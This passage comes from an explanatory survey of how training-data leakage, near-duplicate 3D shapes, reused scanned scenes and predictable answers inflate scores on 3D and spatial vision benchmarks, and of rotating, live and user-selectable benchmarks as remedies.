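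The choice of setting affects how large an improvement appears. The abstract reports a gain of up to 4.6 points in shape classification over earlier models of the same size. This is HyperCL's lead over a version of Uni3D on the cleaned test, after both had trained on the test objects. In the strict setting, the lead is 2.2 points. The difference could arise because HyperCL is better at memorising objects or because it learns more from a few good examples of a rare category, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

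Even the strict setting excludes only the listed files, so a second upload of the same walrus would stay in the training data.

### Near-duplicate shapes

Tatarchenko and colleagues measured how closely the training shapes in ShapeNet resemble the test shapes. Besides the program that predicts a matching training shape from a picture, they built an "oracle" that takes the correct 3D shape and returns the closest training shape. The oracle can't be used in practice because it needs the answer, but it shows the best score possible from copying training shapes. They scored each result by dividing the volume that the returned and correct shapes share by the volume they cover together, so identical shapes score 1.

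For one motorcycle, three reconstruction networks scored between 0.38 and 0.47, the guessing program scored 0.57, and the oracle, which picks the closest training shape, scored 0.76. The oracle was also far ahead of every other method across the whole dataset. So copying the right training shape would have beaten the best reconstruction methods of 2019, even though a shape that scores 0.76 is far from an exact duplicate.

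The networks may have relied on familiar shapes partly because ShapeNet's objects all face a standard direction, which lets a network learn one typical chair and adjust it slightly. *3D Reconstruction of Novel Object Shapes from Single Images* tested this by training one network to predict shapes in the standard direction and another to predict them as they appear from the camera. The score combines how much of the predicted surface lies close to the true one and how much of the true surface lies close to the prediction.

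| Predicted orientation | Categories used in training | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Standard direction | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| As it appears from the camera | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The first network lost a third of its score on new categories, while the second lost about a tenth. The researchers gave both networks exact depth and surface directions instead of photographs, so the result concerns knowledge of shapes rather than the ability to interpret images. This suggests that how much a model benefits from familiar shapes depends on how it was trained as well as on what it was trained on.

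The same team also trained a network on ABC, a collection of mostly mechanical parts, and tested it on ShapeNet's unfamiliar categories. It scored 0.50, almost the same as the 0.51 of a network trained on other ShapeNet categories. In the opposite direction, the network trained on ShapeNet scored 0.44 on ABC and produced no output for 17% of the shapes, while a network trained on ABC scored 0.62. The researchers suggest that ABC's greater variety made the difference. ABC also contains duplicates, which may have contributed if some are in both its training and test sets.

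### Duplicates in design files

Wu, Xiao and Zheng (2021) encountered these duplicates when they used ABC to build DeepCAD, a dataset of about 178,000 mechanical designs. Each design is a sequence of commands, such as drawing a circle and extending it into a cylinder. To reduce leakage, they found the closest training shape for every test shape and discarded the test shape if the two were too similar. They measured similarity by chamfer distance, the average distance from points sampled on each surface to the nearest sampled point on the other.

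This filter removes test shapes that resemble training shapes, but it doesn't remove repeats within the training set or within the test set. A part that appears five times in the test counts five times in the score. Later teams have therefore continued to remove duplicates from DeepCAD, each in its own way:

- *TraceCAD* (2026) compares the commands. The researchers rounded every number in a design to one of 64 levels, computed a hash of the whole sequence and kept one design for each hash. Rounding makes tiny differences in size disappear. But the hash changes if someone draws the same part in a different order.
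- *Rethinking Human Intent-to-CAD* (2026) compares pictures. The researchers converted a hand-drawn sketch of each design into a vector and removed designs whose sketches had a similarity above 0.99. This should find parts that look the same but have different commands. It could also remove parts that differ only on the side the sketch doesn't show.

*CADDesigner* (2025) describes a system that looks up worked examples from a store of 1,000 DeepCAD training designs while it works on a new design. If the store contained a duplicate of a test part, the system could copy its commands, so duplicates could help the system even without training. The researchers removed duplicate designs before choosing the examples and the test parts.

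### Measuring the similarity of shapes

Image encoders that work well for finding near-duplicate photographs are a poor choice for finding near-duplicate 3D shapes. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (Pu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared seven similarity measures on 133 chairs, cars, airplanes and tables produced by 3D generators known to copy their training data. With each measure, the study retrieved the closest training shape to each generated one, and people judged whether the two looked nearly identical.

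Light Field Distance (LFD), a method from 2003, was the most accurate. It draws each object's silhouette from 10 fixed viewpoints, converts each silhouette to a list of numbers and adds up the differences between two objects' lists. Comparing shapes by their Uni3D vectors was nearly as accurate. Two image encoders, DINOv2 and the copy-detection model SSCD, were much less accurate, even with 12 rendered views of each object.

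LFD would suit the re-upholstered chair, because a silhouette contains no colour or texture. It would miss differences that don't affect the outline, such as the shelves inside a closed cabinet. The team excluded from the comparison any shape for which none of the seven measures found a near-identical match, so the results don't show how many copies all seven would miss. LFD's success on four ShapeNet categories also may not carry over to Objaverse, whose objects are much more varied.

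### Which generators copy their training shapes

Pu and colleagues then used LFD to test whether 3D generators memorise training shapes. This matters for benchmarks because a newly generated object may be a copy of a public one. They measured the distance from each generated shape to the closest training shape, and did the same for real shapes held out of training. If the generated shapes are usually closer to the training data than the held-out shapes are, the generator is probably copying.

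A rank test turns this comparison into a single score, based on 100 generated and 100 real shapes. A negative score suggests copying, and a score below about −2 would be unusual if the two groups were equally close to the training data.

| Generator | Score on ShapeNet chairs | Score on the whole training set |
|---|---|---|
| LAS-Diffusion, without a category prompt | −7.02 | – |
| LAS-Diffusion, with a category prompt | −4.93 | 0.46 |
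| Wavelet Generation | −1.35 | – |
| 3DShape2VecSet | 4.56 | 1.07 |
| Michelangelo | 9.25 | −0.33 |
| Trellis (small, large, extra large) | – | −0.67, −1.57, −2.19 |

LAS-Diffusion and Wavelet Generation produced near-exact replicas of training chairs. Pu and colleagues conclude that more recent generators mostly make new shapes. That seems right for 3DShape2VecSet and Michelangelo, although a generator can also score high because its shapes are poor and resemble nothing in the data. The evidence is less reassuring for Trellis, the only model here trained on about 500,000 objects. Its score fell as the model got larger, and the largest version's score is at the edge of what chance would explain. However, Pu and colleagues prompted Trellis with captions from its training data, which they note may lower the score even of a model that generalises well.

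When given a category prompt, LAS-Diffusion copied chairs, but its average score over all categories was slightly positive. An average can therefore hide copying in one category, so a benchmark author who needs only chairs should check them separately.

### Why generators memorised pictures more than shapes

For benchmarks that show rendered pictures, it also matters whether a model remembers an object's shape or only pictures of it. Pu and colleagues compared the two by training one generator on 50,000 objects from Objaverse-XL and another on a single picture of each object, always from the same viewpoint. Both generators used the same text prompts and main network.

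The picture generator memorised more than the shape generator. It scored −8.71 with SSCD, the team's preferred measure for pictures, while the shape generator scored −5.60 with LFD. The difference was larger when the team used SSCD for both (−8.71 against 2.49), but SSCD is unreliable for shapes. The picture generator probably memorised more because a picture from one side contains less information than the full object, and generators of this kind tend to memorise simple data more readily.

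The two generators still used different programs to compress their data, and the picture generator received information about position that the shape generator did not. Both were small by current standards. The experiment is good evidence that a generator can memorise a picture more easily than the object in it, but it doesn't show what happens when a model trains on a dozen pictures of each object.

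The study also found that longer and more specific text prompts increased copying, probably because fewer objects fit each prompt. Rotating each training object by a random multiple of 90 degrees reduced copying, from a score of −3.12 to −1.66 at similar quality, though training took 350,000 steps instead of 200,000. This agrees with the finding that reconstruction networks depend less on familiar shapes when objects don't all face the same way.

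### Checking the source of the test objects

The simplest precaution is to take the test objects from a different source. *Zero-1-to-3* trained its model on Objaverse and tested it on Google Scanned Objects, a set of scanned household items, and RTMV, a set of scenes with 20 objects each. Objaverse's creators confirmed that the test material was not in their dataset.

Such a check takes little effort, and more benchmark authors could ask for one. It rules out shared files but not shared objects, like the duplicates in LocateAnyMesh's test suites. A Sketchfab user could have scanned the same brand of shoe as Google. The check also covers only training on Objaverse. Zero-1-to-3 started from Stable Diffusion, which may have been trained on product photographs of the same household items.

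### Splitting a dataset by its assets

Teams that take training and test questions from the same collection need to keep the same object from appearing in both. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Object*, built MO3D, a set of about 70,000 questions that each compare two or three Objaverse objects. If they had divided the questions at random, the same chair could have appeared beside a table in training and beside a lamp in the test.

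They divided the objects instead, using a graph:

1. Every asset becomes a point in the graph.
2. A line joins two assets if they appear in the same question or come from the same original object.
3. All the assets that lines connect, directly or through other assets, form a group.
4. Each group goes entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set.

Suppose one question compares a chair with a table and another compares the table with a lamp. The chair and the lamp never appear in the same question, but they must stay on the same side of the split because both are compared with the table. The rule about original objects also covers altered copies. In another of the team's tasks, which uses chairs with edits such as thicker legs, every edited version stays on the same side as the original.

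The method works only if questions share few objects. If most objects appear in several randomly chosen groups, nearly all of them end up connected and can't be usefully divided. Benchmark authors can avoid this by dividing the objects first and writing the questions afterwards. The method also relies on records of where each asset came from, so two independent uploads of the same chair could still end up on opposite sides of the split.

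The split keeps the test objects out of the training questions, and Ide and colleagues write that it guarantees that no object leaks into the test. However, their model had earlier been trained on 660,000 short descriptions of objects from Objaverse-Cap3D, the same collection that MO3D's objects come from. Unless the team removed the test objects from that earlier stage, the model had already processed them together with their descriptions.

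The team gave a language model the correct captions of the test objects, without the shapes, and it correctly answered 52.0% of the questions about a particular object in a group. The full model, which received the shapes but no captions, correctly answered 56.3%. A model that had memorised the captions could presumably answer many of the questions without examining the shapes closely.

### Whether a new view of a known object helps

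None of the studies discussed so far directly tests whether a VLM does better on new images of public 3D assets after training on other views of them. The available evidence is indirect and comes from other kinds of models.

OpenShape and Uni3D provide the closest comparison. Their gains of 6 to 8 points are probably larger than the effect of leakage on a typical spatial benchmark. These models received the whole shape again at test time, while a VLM receives one new picture. They also had to name the object, and the training text could help more directly with that than with most spatial questions. The gains also include the benefit of better training data.

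The experiments on generators also suggest a small effect, since a model that remembers pictures more readily than shapes should benefit less from having seen an object when it appears from a new angle. The reconstruction results are a reason for caution, because those networks received one picture from a random viewpoint and relied on familiar shapes to fill in the hidden side. A VLM might do something similar when a question is about the back of an object.

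Ide and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the question, though for a different purpose. They trained a language model only on their own tasks, skipping the training stage that used 660,000 descriptions. Accuracy fell from 56.3% to 47.6% on MO3D's questions about a particular object, and from 33.8% to 24.5% on its comparison questions. Accuracy rose from 37.1% to 66.6% on a task about which parts fit together, which was built from another collection of objects.

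If the descriptions included the test objects, losing exposure to them would lower performance on MO3D but not on the other task. But the team offers another plausible explanation, that a model without this broad preparation specialises in the narrower tasks. The shorter training also changed the component that processes the shapes, which the team had otherwise kept fixed. The model received 3D points rather than pictures, so even a clear result would be only weak evidence about VLMs.

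A direct experiment would be fairly easy to design. A team could split a set of assets in half and fine-tune two copies of the same VLM, one on each half, using twelve views of each object. Both copies would then answer new spatial questions about a thirteenth view of every object in the full set. As in Singh's study of leaked programming answers, differences in the copies' general ability would cancel out. If exactly one copy answered correctly on 20% of the questions, about 2,000 objects with one question each would be enough to distinguish a 2-point advantage from chance. Objaverse-LVIS alone has more than 20 times that many objects.

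## Reused 3D scenes

Scanned rooms and streets are much scarcer than 3D objects, because someone has to visit each place with a scanner. Objaverse has 818,000 objects, while ScanNet, one of the most widely used collections of indoor scans, has only about 1,500 scenes. *Towards Cross-View Point Correspondence in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ScanNet has 2.5 million frames, or roughly 1,700 per scene. ARKitScenes, recorded with Apple mobile devices, has more than 5,000 scans.

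Benchmark authors and model developers therefore often use the same rooms. Each scene also has many frames, so if a team splits them randomly between training and test sets, a test picture may show the same sofa as a training picture taken half a second earlier.

### Many examples from few rooms

A training mixture can include many datasets but cover few places. *Beyond Single Expert* (2026) describes a VLM trained on ScanRefer, Scan2Cap, Multi3DRefer and ScanQA, which cover tasks such as finding a described object and answering questions about a room. All four use the same 562 ScanNet scans and together supply about 144,000 training examples, or about 256 per scan.

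Test sets also draw many questions from a small number of videos. VSTI-Bench, one of the benchmarks used in *SpatialDuet* (2026), has 5,736 questions about 312 ScanNet videos, so one leaked video could affect about 18 questions on average.

Different benchmarks also share scenes. *SpatialBench* (Peng, Li et al., May 2026) compares 41 models that reconstruct 3D scenes from pictures, using 546 scenes from 19 datasets. *Spatial Arena* (Chen, Yang et al., November 2026) introduces a similar benchmark, SpatialArena, which tests 52 models on 23 public datasets. Nine datasets appear in both, including ScanNet++, 7-Scenes and ETH3D. A model trained on the shared scenes could score too high on both benchmarks, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that a score isn't inflated.

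The usual precaution is to divide a dataset by scene instead of by frame. *FoundSurface* (2026) follows ScanNet's official division, with 1,201 scenes for training and 100 for testing. *SpatialDuet* takes the same precaution within VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, by tuning its system on 2,671 questions and testing it on the other 2,459, which are about different rooms.

### How SpatialArena audited 52 models

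Before ranking the models, Chen and colleagues checked which of them had trained on the test scenes:

1. They searched the list of training data in each model's paper for every dataset in the benchmark.
2. If the developers had released their code, they also searched the training configurations and the data loaders, which are the programs that feed examples to a model during training. The code can show which scenes a model used when the paper names only the dataset.
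3. They excluded a dataset from the overall ranking if several models had trained on its test scenes, or on scenes that nobody had shown to be separate from them.
4. They still published the results for excluded datasets in separate tables. They recorded looser overlaps, such as synthetic versions of the same streets, but did not exclude a dataset for them.

ScanNet++ failed the audit because SpatialArena tests models on 20 of its scenes, and 13 models had trained on ScanNet++ without a documented split that excluded those 20. Some of the 13 may not have trained on the test rooms. MapAnything and Déjà View, for example, were trained with some scenes held out, but the auditors could not match those scenes to SpatialArena's. Under the audit's cautious rule, a model counts as a problem until there is evidence that its training scenes were separate from the test scenes. Depth Anything 3 passed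 because it was trained on 230 official training scenes that don't include the test rooms.

SpatialArena had to use the training scenes from Spring, a dataset of rendered film scenes, because Spring's makers don't publish the correct answers for its official test scenes. Six of the models had trained on the same training scenes. Keeping test answers private protects the official test, but it makes other benchmark authors more likely to use scenes that developers are free to train on.

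The researchers' decision to keep KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, is debatable. Several models had trained on Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates five KITTI scenes with computer graphics. The researchers class this as an overlap in domain only, but training on the recreated streets may teach a model something about the layout of the real ones. Peng and colleagues include Virtual KITTI 2 itself among their test datasets, where the overlap would be more direct.

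The audit relied on what developers had disclosed. For most of the remaining public datasets, the researchers found no sign that any model had trained on them, but they note that this doesn't prove none had. They could not check the training data of Qwen3-VL or of three commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so any of the four could have trained on public test scenes.

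This uncertainty about leakage matters less for the finding that the commercial models are worse at judging depth than specialised ones, because leakage would normally make the commercial models look better. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of the three commercial models, still had an average depth error of 23%, while the best specialised model had an error below 12%.

Excluding ScanNet++ protects the ranking but doesn't show how much training on it raised scores. The separate tables could help show this. Leakage would be a likely explanation if the 13 models did better on ScanNet++ than their results elsewhere predict and the models with clean training data did not.

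### New scenes with three times the error

SpatialArena also includes 30 new scenes, 13 indoors and 17 outdoors, which the researchers recorded with a handheld laser scanner and three cameras. They had not released these recordings before, so none of the models could have trained on them.

In the single-image test, a model estimates how far away each point in a picture is. The error for one point is:

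error = |estimated distance − true distance| ÷ true distance

If a wall is 4 metres away and the model estimates 4.4 metres, the error is 10%. Among the 37 models with complete results, the median error was 6.8% on the public datasets and 23.0% on the new scenes. The typical model's error was 3.28 times as high on the new scenes, but only 1.84 times as high when models estimated depth from video.

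Leakage may not explain all of the threefold gap between scores on the public datasets and on the new scenes. The public average already leaves out ScanNet++ and Spring, the two datasets with known problems, and the new scenes differ from the public ones in ways that make them harder.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing the three cameras, one facing forward and nearly upright, and two pointing up and sideways, tilted by a median of 50 degrees. The pictures from all three were new to the models, so leakage can't explain why errors were about twice as high on the tilted pictures, even within the same scene. VGGT-Ω, the most accurate model on the new scenes, had an error of 8.4% on the upright pictures and 16% to 18% on the tilted ones. Its error on the upright pictures was at most 1.8 times its error on the public datasets, compared with about 3 times for all the new pictures.

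The remaining gap may not be due to leakage either. In a typical new picture, the far parts of the scene were 10 times as distant as the near parts, compared with 2 to 4 times in several public datasets. Models were most accurate between 1 and 5 metres and did worse below 1 metre and beyond 20. Chen and colleagues also caution that the tilted pictures show more sky and building fronts, so the tilt may not explain the whole difference between cameras.

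The new scenes therefore show that the models struggle with unfamiliar viewpoints and distances, but not how much of their public scores came from memorization. New scenes with the same viewpoints and range of distances as the public ones would test that better.

### Streets that appear in both training and test

Splitting an outdoor dataset by recording may not prevent leakage, because a car can drive down the same street twice. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied models that map the road around a car using its cameras and other sensors. The models had been trained and tested on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving datasets. Both keep each recording entirely in training or entirely in test, but about 85% of nuScenes's test samples and 42% of Argoverse 2's were within 5 metres of a training sample.

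The researchers divided both datasets again, this time by location, and retrained the models. The score of the best camera-based model, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

Two other results point to memorization, although the new test locations could also have been harder. A model trained on the original split drew a side road that wasn't visible in any of its camera pictures. The researchers also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes recordings, which raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 when the test streets were new. The extra frames had mainly helped it memorize the streets in the training data.

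Chauhan, Kumar and Lohani (2027), in *BhopalMLS*, found much less inflation in a dataset of laser scans from about 10 kilometres of streets in Bhopal, India. Models have to label every scanned point as part of a building, a vehicle, a wire and so on. The team used four survey paths for training, two for tuning and two for testing. The paths ran close together, and the training scans covered 49.8% of the area in the test scans.

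To find out whether this raised scores, the team divided the test into 180 scenes that didn't overlap with the training scenes and 306 that did, then rescored 36 saved sets of predictions on each part. If overlap had inflated the scores, the models should have done worse on the 180 scenes without overlap. They scored 0.33 points higher on those scenes on average in the 12-class version of the task, and 0.08 points lower in the 21-class version.

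The rankings were also similar. The correlation between the rankings on the full test and on the separate scenes was 0.891 with 12 classes and 0.997 with 21. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the full test includes the separate scenes. For the 12-class version, the correlation between the rankings on the separate and overlapping scenes is about 0.81, though the same model comes first on both.

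Chauhan and colleagues point out that the comparison between separate and overlapping scenes partly measures the difference between two paths, because 162 of the 180 separate scenes came from path 7, while most of the overlapping scenes came from path 8. They argue that a real effect of overlap could have stayed hidden only if path 7 happened to be easier by the same amount.

That coincidence may be less unlikely than it sounds. The models differed in how much of their network the team had trained on the Bhopal data. A model that trains only its final layer can memorise little about particular streets, while one that trains all its weights can memorise more. Grouping the published results this way gives the following averages, where a negative number means that models did worse on the separate scenes:

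| Part of the model trained on Bhopal data | 12 classes | 21 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | −0.4 points (5 results) | −1.7 points (10 results) |
| Decoder, or a small set of added weights | +0.5 points (2 results) | +0.2 points (8 results) |
| Final layer only | +1.5 points (3 results) | +1.7 points (8 results) |

This pattern would make sense if path 7 were slightly easier and overlap gave the fully trained models an advantage of 2 to 3 points. It isn't proof, because the models in which only the final layer was trained are also weaker, and the two paths may affect them differently. Comparing overlapping and separate scenes within path 7, which has plenty of both, would remove most of the confound.

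Even an advantage of 3 points would be far smaller than the drop on nuScenes. One likely reason is that the tasks differ. Wires look similar everywhere, so a model can label one in a scan without knowing the street. A road map includes parts that the cameras can't see, and a model that recognises the location can fill them in from memory.

### VSI-Bench and predictable answers

VSI-Bench tests whether VLMs can understand the layout of a room from a video. Its 5,130 questions cover, for example, the number of chairs, the size of the room and the order in which objects appear. According to *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026), the videos come from the validation sets of ScanNet, ScanNet++ and ARKitScenes, so developers can train on other rooms from the same three collections. *Beyond Single Expert* does this with 207,658 questions, about 90% of them about scenes from ScanNet++ and ScanNet.

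Keeping training and test rooms separate doesn't guarantee that a higher score reflects better spatial understanding. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the VLM LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions about training rooms, written with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose 20.4 points, from 36.7% to 57.1%. When the researchers removed the videos, the score still rose 18.8 points, from 25.9% to 44.7%.

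The model had learned which answers were likely. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", and objects such as dishwashers barely vary in size. Reused rooms can't explain the gain without video, because the model trained on different rooms and received no pictures of the test rooms.

Brown and colleagues then removed 2,768 questions with predictable answers and released the other 2,362 as VSI-Bench-Debiased. On this version, fine-tuning raised the score by 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without. More of the improvement now depended on the video, but the model could still guess many answers from patterns it had learned.

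Some results on the debiased version of VSI-Bench are hard to interpret. *Ouroboros-Spatial* reports that its smaller model scored 62.7 on the original and 56.4 on the debiased version, and treats the modest drop as evidence of real spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video lost 5.4 points between the two versions before fine-tuning and 8.4 after it, so a 6.3-point drop doesn't clearly show whether a model understands space or relies on learned patterns. The smaller model's score without video would be more informative.

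Neither testing a model without the video nor debiasing the benchmark would detect reused rooms. A model that had memorised a room would still need the video to recognise it, so its score without video could stay low. The debiased version removes predictable questions, but the remaining questions still use rooms from the same three collections.

The official split between training and test rooms is a better safeguard, but pretrained components can still leak information about the test rooms, just as reused image encoders can. For example, a VLM fine-tuned only on training rooms could still have been exposed to information about VSI-Bench's test rooms if it estimated 3D geometry with π³-X, one of the 13 models that SpatialArena's audit flagged for ScanNet++.

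## Rotating the test material and letting users choose the dataset

If AI models may have trained on a benchmark's images, objects or scenes, its developers can change that material and keep the same task and scoring. A rotating benchmark replaces the material at intervals. A user-selectable benchmark lets whoever runs the test choose the source dataset, then builds the test items from it.

### What such a benchmark needs

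A program that builds a spatial test from a dataset of the user's choice needs six parts:

1. An importer reads the images or meshes, together with any labels.
2. Filters discard broken files, duplicates and unsuitable objects, such as a stool with no clear front.
3. A renderer makes new pictures from the meshes. For photographs, a cropper cuts out the part the question is about.
4. A question template has gaps for the objects, as in "Which is nearer to the camera, the ___ or the ___?"
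5. A solver works out the correct answer from the known geometry or labels.
6. A record lists every item in the test, with the file's hash, the dataset version, the camera position and the random seed (the starting number that makes a program's random choices repeatable).

The record is easy to neglect, but without it nobody can later compare the test items with a model's training data or give another model exactly the same test.

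### Questions made to order

*Task Me Anything* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program with most of these parts. It contains 28 generators, each for one kind of question, such as counting objects or naming a colour. A generator first lists its possible "task plans". A plan might specify two apples, one at the top right and one at the bottom left. The program creates no pictures at this stage, so it can list millions of plans with little computation.

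If a user wants to know which model is best at recognising the shapes of rotating objects, the program selects the matching plans, arranges 3D models on a virtual table, renders the scene in Blender, and fills in the question, the correct answer and some plausible wrong ones. The same source data and random seed always produce the same items. The program can make more than 750 million questions.

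The items seem sound, since two people who answered a sample got between 92% and 100% right, depending on the generator. Across 18 models, performance on rendered tabletop scenes had a correlation of 0.79 with performance on real photographs, so the models ranked in roughly the same order on both.

However, users can choose only the task, not the dataset. All 1,996 3D objects in the program come from Objaverse-LVIS, and its photographs come from Visual Genome, a public collection with detailed labels. A model trained on all of Objaverse has already processed all of these objects, no matter how many questions the program generates about them. Adding another collection is possible but laborious, because the team labelled each object's colour, material, shape and visible angles by hand.

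### Joining seven shape collections

*Beyond Complete Shapes* (Ehm, El Amrani and colleagues, 2024) combines seven public collections of human and animal shapes into a benchmark called BeCoS. The task is to match points on one 3D shape to the corresponding points on another, such as the left front knee of a horse and of a cow. The team wanted a larger and more realistic test and wasn't trying to address leakage, but their program changes familiar shapes considerably. It rebuilds each surface from a different set of 9,000 to 10,000 points, rotates the shape by a random angle around its vertical axis and, in some tasks, removes the parts that a scanner on one side would miss.

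In the team's tests, random rotation alone noticeably lowered the accuracy of methods that match an incomplete shape to a complete one. The original collections keep most shapes in a standard orientation, and the methods had come to rely on that.

The program can take in new collections, but a person first has to mark matching landmarks on two template shapes for each new group of shapes. The program then bends one template into the other and extends the point-by-point match to the rest of the group. The more two animals differ, the more landmarks the person has to mark.

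### Why a folder of meshes is not enough

Neither program lets a user run tests on an arbitrary folder of meshes. The main obstacle is that a mesh file describes a surface but often lacks a reliable name, a real-world size or a marked front. A question about "the chair" needs the name, and one about whether the chair would fit under a table needs the size.

A narrower benchmark could avoid most of this. The renderer could draw a red dot and a blue dot on two surfaces, and the question would be which dot is nearer to the camera. The renderer can compute both distances exactly, so nobody has to label the objects. This test could use almost any folder of intact meshes, but it would leave out every question that depends on what the objects are. Photographs are harder to use because an ordinary image file doesn't record how far away anything is.

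### New questions from new papers

Live benchmarks collect fresh material on a schedule. *LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) takes its questions from the figures and tables in recent scientific papers on the preprint site arXiv. The first version had 16,328 questions from 250 papers. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the team dropped the roughly 30% that a language model consistently answered correctly without seeing the images. Claude Sonnet then checked the remaining answers. The team verified 1,000 questions by hand, and the models' scores on those differed from their scores on the full set by a little over two points on average.

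The team also made a version from papers published in 2010, which allows a rough check for leakage. The models could have trained on those papers, though not on the questions. If exposure to the figures helped much, scores on the old papers should be higher. On figure questions, Claude Sonnet scored about 75% on both the old and the new papers, and Qwen2-VL about 67% on both. GPT-4o scored 51% on the old papers and 60% on the new ones. There is no sign of an advantage from exposure, although figures from 2010 may be harder to read, which could hide one.

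Shabtay and colleagues see a hint of contamination in how some models' ranks differ between benchmarks. They compared each model's rank on their benchmark with its average rank on three older ones, ChartQA, DocVQA and AI2D. Two models from the same family, IXC2.5 and IXC2-4KHD, ranked more than four places lower on the new benchmark. But the older benchmarks also test different skills, such as reading scanned documents and school science diagrams.

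Another experiment gives further reason for doubt. It used the same papers but swapped the two main roles, so that Claude wrote the questions and GPT-4o checked them. On figure questions, IXC2-4KHD fell five places and GPT-4o fell four. The average score across all models moved by 3.1 points on figure questions and 8.7 points on table questions. Changing the question writer can therefore move a model's rank as much as the supposed contamination did, even when the source papers stay the same.

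### An update for 30 dollars

In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out to replace the images in MMBench, a benchmark that tests 20 visual skills, and keep everything else as similar as possible. Their program first describes the pictures usually used for each skill, such as the maps in many questions about spatial relations. It then searches the web for pictures uploaded within the past year.

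A vision-language model inspects the first ten results of each search. If it accepts at least seven, the program keeps the search terms. Otherwise, the program rewrites them, for at most three rounds. Other models write a question, an answer and a step-by-step plan for checking the answer. Separate tools carry out the plan by detecting objects, estimating distances or reading text. A language model that never receives the picture then derives its own answer from the tools' output, and the program keeps the item only if that answer matches the original one.

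This produced 5,900 items in one to two hours for about $30. In manual checks, 96% of the answers were correct. That is good for the price, but the 4% error rate is at least as large as many of the leakage effects that rotation is supposed to remove.

The team then looked for signs of memorisation by measuring how confident one model, Qwen2.5-VL, was in its answers to the original questions and to reworded versions. A model that has memorised a question should be more confident with the original wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.012 on MMBench and 0.006 on the new benchmark.

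Two details suggest that the method measures more than memorisation, which makes the smaller difference less encouraging. The difference on the new benchmark was statistically significant, although Qwen2.5-VL can hardly have memorised questions that were new. The team also found differences of about 0.04 on edited copies of benchmark items, several times higher than for the unedited MMBench, and editing an item shouldn't make a model remember it better. The researchers describe the measure as a proxy and note that it mainly picks up memorised text, so it is weak evidence of whether a model has seen the pictures.

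### Editing existing items

Yang and colleagues modify existing test items instead of collecting new pictures. Their method, vision-language bootstrapping, changes the picture or the question while keeping the correct answer the same. GPT-4V suggests an object to add or remove, and an image editor makes the change. The editor can also extend the picture beyond its original frame. The method can change the question by substituting synonyms, rephrasing it, or adding helpful or distracting context. A second VLM checks whether the original answer is still correct. After five failed attempts, the program keeps the original item, so the new version may contain some unchanged items.

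The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy after each change to the pictures. The MMBench and SEEDBench figures are for samples of those benchmarks.

| Change to the picture | SEEDBench | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 87.4% | 77.6% |
| Add an object | 70.9% | 82.3% | 71.0% |
| Extend the picture | 73.7% | 85.3% | 72.3% |
| Remove an object | 78.1% | 89.1% | 78.5% |

If the original scores had depended on memorised pictures, we would expect them to fall after any substantial edit. Removing an object also changes the picture, but GPT-4o did slightly better afterwards. The simplest explanation is that the more cluttered a picture is, the harder the questions are. Memorisation may still affect the scores, but these results can't separate its effect from that of difficulty.

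The method is also weak against full leakage. Park and colleagues' image edits change the correct answer, but this method keeps it the same, so a model can reuse an answer it has memorised.

Yang and colleagues report that far fewer of the edited items overlap with training data. However, they measured overlap with the same similarity search as before, which can miss edited pictures that the model still recognizes from training.

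### The replacement has to be unseen

New stimuli remove leakage only if the tested models haven't trained on them. Suppose a program can choose among *K* public datasets and a model has trained on *m* of them. If the program picks one at random, then:

probability of picking a seen dataset = *m* ÷ *K*

If four of ten datasets have been seen, a dataset picked at random has a 40% chance of being familiar. With three datasets, the chance that all are familiar falls to about 3%, but the chance that at least one is familiar rises to 83%.

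The formula assumes every dataset is equally likely to be chosen, so the program has to pick the dataset first and then the items. In BeCoS, for example, DeformingThings4D is one of seven collections but supplies 2,198 of the 2,543 shapes. If a model had trained on that collection alone, picking a collection at random would select it 14% of the time, while picking a shape at random from the whole benchmark would select one of its shapes 86% of the time.

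The formula also assumes that the datasets don't overlap. Switching from COCO to Visual Genome gains little, because Visual Genome's photographs are also in COCO. The same is true of switching from Objaverse to Objaverse-XL.

3D collections can overlap without any record of it. *LocateAnyMesh* reports duplicates in its simulated test suites, whose objects came from the same collections as the training objects. The researchers found no duplicates in seven collections of real objects not used in training. Using a separate source worked better than holding back part of a collection used for training, though the search could have missed some copies.

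Outsiders rarely know *m* for a commercial model, and it can grow. Once a benchmark publishes its list of datasets, any developer can download them all, and may have good reasons to. A fixed list of public datasets therefore offers less protection every year, even if the program picks from it at random.

Live benchmarks rely on dates instead of lists. A picture that didn't exist when a developer collected its training data can't be in that data. An upload date is weaker evidence, since people often upload old pictures. In one question from the new version of MMBench, the model has to name the museum in a picture of the Louvre's glass pyramid. The photograph may be recent, but any large web crawl contains thousands like it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that new images can't rule out memorisation of common objects and scenes.

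Newly collected web pictures can also end up in later training data. One test item shows a set of glass bottles and asks how many there are. The answer is eight, and the picture's title on the web mentions an "8 Pack". A later crawl could save the picture and title together, and a model trained on that pair would have seen something close to the answer, even if nobody had published the question. Each version of a live benchmark is therefore a fair test only for models whose training data predates it. Reporting a score with the version's date and the model's training cutoff would let readers check this.

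### What happened when researchers collected ImageNet again

A new version may also be harder or easier than the old one. The best-known example is a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected 10,000 new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidates from Flickr and asked crowdworkers whether each one showed the intended category.

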